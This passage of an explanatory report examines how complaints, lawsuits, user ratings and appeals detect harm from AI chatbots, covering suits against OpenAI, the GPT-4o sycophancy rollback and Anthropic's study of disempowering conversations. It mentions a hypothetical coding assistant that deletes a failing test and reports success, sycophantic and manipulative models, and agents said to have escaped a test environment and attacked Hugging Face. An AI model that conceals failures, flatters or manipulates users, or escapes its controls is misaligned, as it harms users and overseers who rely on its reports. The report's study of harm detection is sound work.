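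*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes two further problems. People who raise the alarm too readily may teach the listener to ignore them. Complaints also tend to be one-sided. Students, for example, protest about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) shows that officials who want to avoid complaints may give people what they ask for when they should refuse. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast 2002) concludes that consumer feedback improves decisions when consumers and overseers want the same thing but can do damage when they don't. A company that judged its chatbot by the number of complaints would have the same problem, because users rarely complain about an answer they wanted to hear.

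*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints about wages and safety with how well each industry obeyed the law. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but differences in compliance explained little of that variation. Inspectors who relied only on complaints would often have gone to the wrong industries.

### How many victims before the first report

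Even so, a channel that misses nearly everyone can reveal a defect that harms enough people. Let *r* be the reporting rate and *n* the number of people harmed. Each victim stays silent with probability 1 − *r*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At a reporting rate of 2.5 percent, the rate for malpractice claims in Utah and Colorado, the chance of at least one report reaches 95 percent after 120 harms. On average, the first report comes from the 40th victim. The next table applies the formula to some of the measured reporting rates.

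| Channel | Reporting rate | Average number harmed up to the first report | Number harmed for a 95% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claims, lower end of the confidence interval | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Workers' reports to government agencies | 1.4% | 71 | 213 |
| Malpractice claims, Utah and Colorado | 2.5% | 40 | 119 |
| Drug reactions, typical study | 6% | 17 | 49 |
| Hospital incident reports, 2008 | 14% | 7 | 20 |

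Nobody knows which of these rates, if any, applies to a given AI system. Whether a rate is tolerable depends on how serious the harm is. A company could hardly accept 40 deaths before it hears about a problem, though it might accept 40 wrong refunds.

One report may not be enough to act on. If 2.5 percent of harmed people report it, about 250 people have to be harmed for a 95 percent chance of at least three reports.

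The calculation also depends heavily on victims deciding independently whether to report. A reporting rate of 2.5 percent could mean that every victim has a 1 in 40 chance of reporting, or that victims always report one kind of harm in 40 and never report the other 39. In the second case, 120 harms of one randomly chosen kind have only a 2.5 percent chance of producing a report. Real harms probably fall somewhere in between, so the table is optimistic for the kinds that people find hard to recognise.

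### Picking out true reports from the noise

The calculation so far ignores people who complain about harm that the system did not cause. If a million people use a chatbot and 0.1 percent of them complain mistakenly each month, the company can expect about 1,000 false complaints a month, with a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. An analyst who treats an excess of two standard deviations as a warning therefore needs about 64 extra complaints. If only 2.5 percent of victims complain, 64 true complaints represent about 2,560 people harmed.

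Even then, the analyst would notice only about half the time, because chance can push the number of complaints below the threshold as easily as above it. The system would have to harm about 4,700 people for complaints to have a 95 percent chance of crossing the threshold. The analyst also needs to know the normal rate of false complaints very precisely. If a news story raised that rate from 0.1 to 0.107 percent, the company would receive 70 more complaints without any additional harm.

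A larger number of users makes a small risk easier to detect:

| Users | Expected false complaints | True complaints needed | People harmed | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 280 | 2.8% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 64 | 2,560 | 0.26% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 633 | 25,320 | 0.025% |

With 100 times as many users, the analyst can detect a risk about a tenth as large. AI systems have this advantage over doctors because all reports of a mistake that one model makes 120 times concern the same defect, which the company can fix for everybody. If 120 doctors each made that mistake once, a single malpractice claim would reveal something about only one of them. Splitting the million users among 100 unrelated chatbots would lose this advantage, since each company would need 280 victims before it noticed anything. But a larger system harms more people before it crosses the threshold,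 and one with 100 million users will have harmed 25,000 by then (fourth column).

Analysts can detect a harm from far fewer victims if it is easy to recognise, because they can then ignore most of the mistaken complaints. Suppose that only one mistaken complaint in a thousand is about ibuprofen and blood thinners, so that the company would expect one such complaint a month. Receiving four in a month would be about as surprising as an excess of two standard deviations, and about 120 victims would be enough to produce the other three.

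Drug regulators rely on the same principle. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* notes that analysts first proposed a threshold of three reports for reactions that are otherwise extremely rare, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, which has a background risk of about 0.00012 percent. The background risk of pathological gambling is 1.1 percent, roughly 9,000 times as high, so three reports of it among people who take a drug could easily be a coincidence. Voluntary reports have worked despite the low reporting rate. In *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, Stricker (2018) considers them, together with the medical literature, the most effective system for recognising new drug reactions since the thalidomide disaster.

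### Harms that more users will not reveal

Low reporting is therefore tolerable when a system repeats the same harm many times, victims can recognise it, and each instance is mild enough that a company can wait for reports to come in. Some of the harms AI researchers worry about most do not meet these conditions.

A catastrophe may happen only once. If it is large enough, everyone will learn of it without complaints or lawsuits, but too late to prevent it. Reports of earlier near misses could have helped prevent it, but a near miss injures no one, so no one has a reason to file a claim.

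An AI can repeat concealed conduct any number of times without anyone reporting it. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test and says that every test passed, a user who believes this will see no reason to complain. When the reporting rate is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of detection, whether there are ten harms or ten million. Wider use, which helps to expose defects that users can recognise, then only spreads the harm.

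Other harms are visible only when you compare many cases. A job applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell that the software rejects similar people more often than it should. A chatbot user may even approve of a harmful reply.

For these cases, a company or regulator needs to check conversations itself as well as respond to complaints. If one conversation in 400 contains a harm that reviewers can recognise, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, even if no user complains. The sample would also show roughly how common the harm is. But random checks are poor at finding rare harms. If the harm occurs once in a million conversations, the same sample has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including it. Complaints could be more likely to reveal it. Among 100 million conversations there would be about 100 victims, and if each had a 2.5 percent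 chance of complaining, the chance of at least one report would be 92 percent.

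## Lawsuits against AI companies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, and Google, which had supported the company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself, according to AI Directory, a website that summarises AI news. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of suits over injuries that the plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT.

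Almost all the claims in these suits are still unproven. In May 2025, a federal judge let Garcia pursue her claims of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. No court appears to have found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths, so nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of AI lawsuits the way reviewers did for malpractice claims.

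### Counting the suits

On November 6, 2025, two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits against OpenAI. They represented six adults and one teenager; four of the seven had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic (too eager to please) and psychologically manipulative.

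Later plaintiffs have alleged other kinds of harm. A pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for delaying his treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In April 2026, the law firm Edelson filed seven suits for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Edelson, 2026).

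Several people have tried to count the suits. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World updated its tally in *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) the day after the seven suits were filed. Plaintiffs' lawyers later gave a California judge their own figure, which Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The blog then published a new tally in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). The latest number comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

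| Date | Suits counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | Product liability suits against OpenAI | 8 |
| July 24, 2026 | Suits alleging that ChatGPT led people to suicide or other harm | about 24 |
| October 15, 2026 | All injury suits and state suits against OpenAI | about 80 |
| December 1, 2026 | Suits coordinated before one judge in San Francisco | 33 |

The rows count different things, so they don't show a trend, and the drop from 80 to 33 doesn't mean that anyone withdrew a suit. The blogger calls the figure of 80 unofficial. The same page lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but the court filing it links to is against Character.AI.

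Even a perfect count of lawsuits would show when lawyers filed them rather than when people were hurt. Tech Justice Law (2026), as the second group now calls itself, expects its newest cases to join the San Francisco proceeding, which concerns the design and release of GPT-4o. A suit filed in late 2026 may therefore concern a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

The number of lawsuits also depends on how hard lawyers look for clients. AEI, an American think tank, observes that many law firms are setting up practices for AI suicide cases. Lieff Cabraser, for example, has a web page called *AI Chatbot Dangers* that invites parents to contact the firm if a chatbot urged their child towards self-harm. Such advertising can raise the number of suits even if the chatbot hasn't changed, much as lawsuits raised the number of reports linking vaccines to autism.

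### Suits by the states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on October 14, and California and Oregon followed in November. Under consumer protection law, a state can sue a company for misleading the public without waiting for an injured person to hire a lawyer, so these suits could reveal harm that victims never reported.

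According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states say that ChatGPT has assisted with suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also complain of bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

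The eight states that sued OpenAI on one day used the same outside lawyers, and their court filings share long identical passages, so their lawsuits are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be. Suppose a state is twice as likely to sue if OpenAI misled the public as it is if OpenAI did not. Eight independent decisions to sue would multiply the odds that OpenAI misled the public by 2⁸, or 256. If one state investigated and seven copied its filing, the odds would only double. The actual multiplier is probably in between, since each attorney general had to decide that the case was worth bringing.

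Oregon's suit relies even more openly on other people's cases. The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, which arose from incidents across the country, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), cites suicides by young people and studies of the chatbot. An analyst who counted the Raine and Oregon suits as two separate signs of harm would partly be counting Adam Raine's case twice.

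Money may also have affected the timing. Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion from OpenAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had agreed in August to a settlement with states over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts it at $16.7 billion. A settlement that large gave states more reason to sue a technology company, even if they had learned nothing new about ChatGPT.

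Some of the states' allegations don't depend on victims. Oregon alleges that a version of ChatGPT for teenagers fails to alert parents when a child asks about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Anyone can test that by opening an account and asking about one of these subjects. A state that ran such tests regularly could find the fault before any child was hurt. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of monitoring police-patrol oversight.

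### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI disputes the claims on several grounds. In the Raine case, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted, and had repeatedly refused to answer questions about self-harm, according to AEI. A woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In San Francisco, it argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability.

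When the eight states sued, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company has said these protections include parental controls and reminders to take a break.

The two sides' accounts of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT can both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still answer a question it should have refused. A court can settle what ChatGPT wrote by reading the transcript. That transcript records ChatGPT's conduct more completely than a hospital chart records a doctor's.

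Establishing what the conversations caused is much harder. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. Among the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, many would have died this way even if it had never existed, and some of them will have discussed their suicidal thoughts with it. A transcript is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused a death if it only mentions suicide, but much stronger evidence if the chatbot introduces the idea or talks the user out of seeking help.

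### A case from conversation to court

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. The dates below come from Focal News and from Tech Justice Law, which represents the family. All claims about the chatbot's conduct are the family's allegations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Mathias starts using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith |
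| Early 2026 | ChatGPT acts as a philosophy mentor and, unprompted, introduces bleak ideas about life |
| Late March 2026 | He expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT neither ends the conversation nor alerts emergency services |
| April 22, 2026 | He mentions posts that he wants to appear after his death, and ChatGPT helps to schedule them |
| April 2026 | He dies. His father watches a final video and suspects that something was wrong |
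| The next three months | Police examine his devices, and the family hears nothing |
| October 14, 2026 | The family sues |
| December 1, 2026 | The case is one of 33 before the same judge, with no outcome |

The family filed 25 weeks after the April 22 conversation, sooner than the median malpractice claimant, who took about a year. The outcome could still be years away. OpenAI had the conversations on its servers from the start, so if the family's account is right, the company could have found the late March exchange more than six months before the court filing made it public.

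Nobody in the family was worried about ChatGPT while Mathias was alive. He could not complain after his death, so the case came to light only because his father was suspicious, the conversations survived, and American lawyers took it on. Tech Justice Law says the police found no family or emotional cause for the death. That fits the family's account, but the statement comes from the family's own lawyers, and investigators can easily miss such a cause.

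OpenAI released its version of ChatGPT for teenagers before Oregon sued in November. Nothing links the release to the Habib case, and by then the company had been defending suits over teenage suicide for more than a year.

### Whether the suits revealed the problem

Habib's suit may have drawn attention to a variant of the problem, in which a conversation about philosophy gradually becomes dangerous. But the general danger was already public knowledge, because Garcia had described a similar death in court 18 months before Mathias died.

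In the Raine case, OpenAI was aware of at least part of the problem about four months before the parents sued. In late April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after about a week, saying the update had made the model too sycophantic. Edelson, the Raines' law firm, points out that this was less than three weeks after Adam's death. The update can't have contributed to his death, because it came out about two weeks afterwards, but its withdrawal shows that OpenAI's staff and users had already recognised that the model could be dangerously agreeable.

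OpenAI may also have had warnings about Adam himself. His parents allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. TruLaw's *AI Suicide Lawsuit*, an advertisement for clients, repeats the figure. If the figure is right, OpenAI had a detector far more sensitive than any lawsuit, and the failure was in how the company responded to its alerts.

The seven suits filed in November 2025 support a similar conclusion. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaints that there had been internal warnings about GPT-4o. Discovery could not have begun by then, so the allegation must rest mostly on information that had already left OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the state suits also draw on whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions.

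California's suit against OpenAI followed the same course. It concerns a July 2026 incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state sued on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), about four months after Hugging Face noticed the attack.

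So far, lawsuits have mostly publicised harm that somebody had already noticed. This is still useful, because parents, journalists and legislators can learn from a family's court filing about a problem that only a few employees knew about. But this record is poor evidence that lawsuits would reveal a danger nobody was looking for.

### People missing from the docket

Most of the known plaintiffs are families of people who died. Survivors who sue tend to have severe injuries. Two plaintiffs in Tech Justice Law's October suits say ChatGPT caused their psychosis, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who blames it for a suicide attempt. Someone who lost a week's sleep, or took the wrong painkiller and recovered, is unlikely to sue. Lieff Cabraser mentions "significant" financial losses, and TruLaw charges no fee unless it wins, so neither firm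 has much reason to take a small case.

Malpractice lawyers also tend to avoid cases about children, who have no earnings to lose, yet the best-known chatbot suits are about teenagers. These cases probably attract lawyers for other reasons. Jurors may be angry enough at a rich company to award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The cases also bring publicity, and Edelson advertises that it filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, the first suit linking a chatbot to a homicide and the first over a chatbot's alleged help in planning a mass killing. Lawyers who bring many similar cases can also use the same experts and documents in all of them.

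A saved conversation matters even more. Mathias Habib's father could report that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. A family that can't unlock a phone, or whose child deleted the conversations, may never suspect the chatbot, and if it does, it has little to show a lawyer. OpenAI might still have a copy, but the family would probably have to sue before demanding it.

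Some plaintiffs are from outside the United States. Besides the Habibs and the families from Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. But Habib is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated group, and his father had to find American lawyers. Foreign victims who don't speak English, or don't know that they can sue in California, are much less likely to appear in these lawsuits.

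Researchers can also miss suits that have been filed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute helps run a tracker of technology cases that focuses mainly on American federal courts. Most of the suits against OpenAI described here are in state courts, so a researcher who relied on federal cases would miss most of them.

Nobody knows what fraction of injuries lead to lawsuits, so eighty suits might represent a few hundred injuries or many thousands. Estimates of how many users have risky conversations don't provide that fraction, because most such conversations injure nobody.

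### Coordination and settlement

California has grouped many of the private suits before one judge, Ethan Schulman. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to demand the same documents dozens of times, and an expert who compares the cases might notice a pattern that no single family could see. But the grouping also gives a few lawyers much influence over which failures the court examines. If they build their cases around GPT-4o's sycophancy, they may have little reason to look for unrelated faults.

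Counting lawsuits can also overstate the number of separate incidents, because several suits may concern the same one. All seven Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, concern one shooting, which should be counted once when using lawsuits to find defects. The number of suits also doesn't show how many people were hurt, so it can't be used to count victims.

The state suits are less centralised. After the October filings, nine state courts, including Florida's, were due to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The copied passages add little evidence now, but decisions by nine judges who had each heard witnesses would add much more.

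Settlements may prevent that. According to AI Directory, Character.AI agreed to settle the Garcia case in January 2026, with time for the parties to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. A settlement gives a family money without years of litigation, and they can't be expected to refuse it for the sake of research. But it usually ends the exchange of documents, and no jury decides what the chatbot did or whether it caused the death. Plaintiffs suing AI companies are following the strategy that reshaped social media litigation (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so more settlements seem likely.

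As in malpractice cases, a settlement payment is probably only modest evidence of fault, because a company may settle to avoid a trial about a child's death. Malpractice insurers later let researchers study their files, but AI companies have no comparable arrangement. If they gave independent reviewers confidential access to settled cases, families could accept a settlement without preventing reviewers from examining the evidence.

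### What governments have demanded

Government investigators can demand a company's records without waiting for a private suit. California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued seven weeks later. Some of its allegations may come from documents that OpenAI handed over, but OpenAI had already made public statements about the attack.

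In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

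These demands could reveal harm that no victim has reported, because they cover incidents that employees recorded themselves. But the public has so far learned little except that the FTC made them. The agency generally keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates, so the information may help outside researchers only long after it helps the FTC, if at all.

A subpoena is also limited by what the company noticed. If OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is correct, its staff could not have listed the attack among known incidents during the first few days. Investigators would have had to search the raw records of the agents' actions.

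### Liability for harm that nobody could pay for

The threat of lawsuits might make AI companies more careful, even if lawsuits reveal few new dangers. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI companies decide how much risk to take, but most of the people they might hurt have no say. If the companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would have a reason to find the best precautions themselves, and regulators would not need to identify those precautions in advance.

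Weil argues that negligence law is not enough, because a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. For a system that nobody fully understands, there may be no such precaution short of not releasing it. He therefore wants courts to treat developing the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. The company would have to pay for the resulting harm no matter how careful it had been.

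That still leaves disasters too large for any company to pay for. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and no insurer would cover the difference.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but he would drop that requirement. Suppose the same fault also causes 20 small incidents a year, each with $1 million of damage. If courts added about $5 million in punitive damages to each award, the company would pay roughly $100 million a year for the risk of disaster, and would have good reason to fix the fault before the disaster.

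This calculation assumes that every small incident leads to a successful claim. If only 2.5 percent did, the company would face one successful claim every two years on average and would pay about $2.5 million a year in punitive damages. Courts could in theory correct for the missing claims by dividing each award by the chance of detection, which would raise it from $5 million to $200 million. But they would have to know that chance, which can't be learned from lawsuits. An award of 200 times the compensation would also be far above the single-digit multiples that the US Supreme Court treated as the usual limit in State Farm v. Campbell (2003).

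Awards of that size would also attract unfounded claims. A lawyer who takes a third of any award and has a 1 percent chance of winning $200 million would expect to earn about $670,000, several times the cost of litigating a typical malpractice case.

The larger problem is that companies can influence whether harms are detected. A company's expected payout is the number of harms multiplied by the chance that each leads to a successful claim and by the average award. Halving the chance of a successful claim reduces the payout as much as halving the number of harms, and may cost less to do. To lower that chance, a company could keep fewer records, settle early in return for silence, or avoid looking into conduct that users have not noticed. Higher awards therefore increase the incentive to conceal harm as well as the incentive to prevent it.

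Weil's proposal works best when harm has a victim who notices it and can prove its cause. The attack on Hugging Face was close to such a case, because the target was a technology company that discovered the intrusion itself, and the damage was probably small compared with what such agents might do elsewhere. The proposal would do little about an AI that conceals its misconduct from the user, or about a near miss that injures nobody, because nobody would sue in either case.

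Weil also proposes that companies carry liability insurance in proportion to the risks they take. An insurer could insist on inspecting a system before covering it, and might find a fault before anyone is hurt. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If victims seldom sue, an insurer has less reason to inspect closely and could charge little to cover a dangerous system.

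## User ratings, complaints and appeals

Clicking a thumbs-down button or asking an insurer to reconsider a decision takes far less effort than suing, so ratings, complaints and appeals should detect more harm than lawsuits do. But they depend on people recognising that something went wrong, and some users enjoy the conversations that harm them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them using one or more reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

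OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal based on these ratings and other changes, such as better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but nobody has shown that they caused it alone.

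OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None before release |

OpenAI released the update because its numbers were favourable, despite the unease of a few experts. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had persuaded the company to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI doesn't say how much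 the public complaints influenced that decision.

The trial and the public complaints probably led to opposite conclusions because only the trial measured an average. If 5 percent of the people in a trial find a model alarming and the rest like it slightly more than the old one, the average rating can still go up. After release, the same 5 percent can post examples that others recognise from their own conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 5 percent would be 25 million people. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users also noticed the change without being told to look for it.

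Complaints exposed the problem quickly here because the flattery was crude and millions of people saw it at once. More subtle flattery might have received the same good ratings and far fewer complaints. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if user trials look good.

### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Researchers have to identify harmful conversations without using ratings before they can learn how users rate them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this for Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

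The sample consisted of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Much as nurses screened hospital records for physicians in the New York malpractice study, a small AI model first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. These were the levels for false beliefs:

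| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or makes up information |

The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having a severe risk of false beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

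Moderate cases were more common, and the overall rate varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those about health. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all conversations. A company that reviewed a random sample would therefore spend much of its time on conversations about code.

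These ratings describe what could happen to a user, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In some of these, Claude had agreed that the user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy, and the user had ended a relationship or confronted the supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude had written and immediately regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

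The ratings depend on an AI model's judgment, which the researchers checked against human labels. The model's ratings were within one level of the human labels more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every severe case as moderate would pass. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. The study is therefore more reliable on whether these conversations occur, and on which subjects, than on exactly how often.

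The researchers then turned to a second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in the whole sample:

| Conversations with | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
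| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgment that was not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users seem to have disliked the conversations when they realised something had gone wrong, and liked them when they did not. The method partly creates this contrast, because the researchers often identified the last two groups by expressions of regret. Someone who tells a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, while someone who thanks it for opening their eyes probably will.

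Sharma and colleagues could not show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. People who ask a chatbot for emotional support may rate it generously regardless of its replies, although the pattern held in every subject area. Whatever the cause, a company that searches for harm among its worst-rated conversations will miss these cases.

### When harm pleases the user

Nearly all negligent medical injuries go without a malpractice claim, but negligence is more likely when a claim is filed. With user ratings, a conversation that gets a thumbs-down can be less likely than average to be harmful. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and dislike 30 percent of the harmless ones but only 20 percent of the harmful ones. Then 20 of the 2,990 disliked conversations are harmful, or about 0.7 percent, compared with 1 percent of all rated conversations.

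| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 2,970 | 2,990 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 6,930 | 7,010 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Users give a thumbs-down to 20 percent of harmful conversations and 30 percent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who reads only disliked conversations would need to read about 150 to find a harmful one, compared with 100 if they chose at random.

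More users make this problem worse. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful conversations from 1 to 10 percent, and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 70.1 to 71 percent as a result. With about 20,000 ratings of each version, that difference would be statistically significant, giving the company good evidence that users prefer the more harmful version. With a weak signal, such as rare complaints, the company would merely take longer to notice the harm.

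When users rate harmful responses highly, a company that trains its model on those ratings rewards the harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when such users were only 2 percent of the total, and treated the others normally. OpenAI's 2025 update had a milder version of the same problem with real users.

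Companies often train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer, and use its scores as a reward, rather than training on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random, so it neither favoured such replies, as raw ratings might have, nor screened them out.

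Ratings also miss users who click neither button. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not give the share of conversations that users rate, and the share cannot be calculated from Anthropic's second sample, because every conversation in that sample has a rating. If users rated 1 conversation in 100, about 11 of the roughly 1,140 conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs in the December sample would have had a rating.

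Changes in who gives ratings can also look like changes in the chatbot. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose during 2025, particularly after May. Claude may have become more disempowering, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The researchers also suggest that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users have less reason to rate ordinary conversations. Conversations with a risk of disempowerment would then make up more of the rated sample even if they had become no more common.

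### Appeals against denied medical care

Chatbot users see what the chatbot writes, but a patient whose insurer uses software to decide what care to cover may see only the decision. In the United States, this can happen to people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of those eligible for Medicare. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval in advance for some services, such as a stay in a nursing home.

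When an insurer denies coverage, the patient learns that they have lost something and who is responsible. These are the first two steps to a dispute, naming and blaming, so the patient only has to decide whether to appeal. Most denials still go unchallenged, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of data that insurers must submit to the government.

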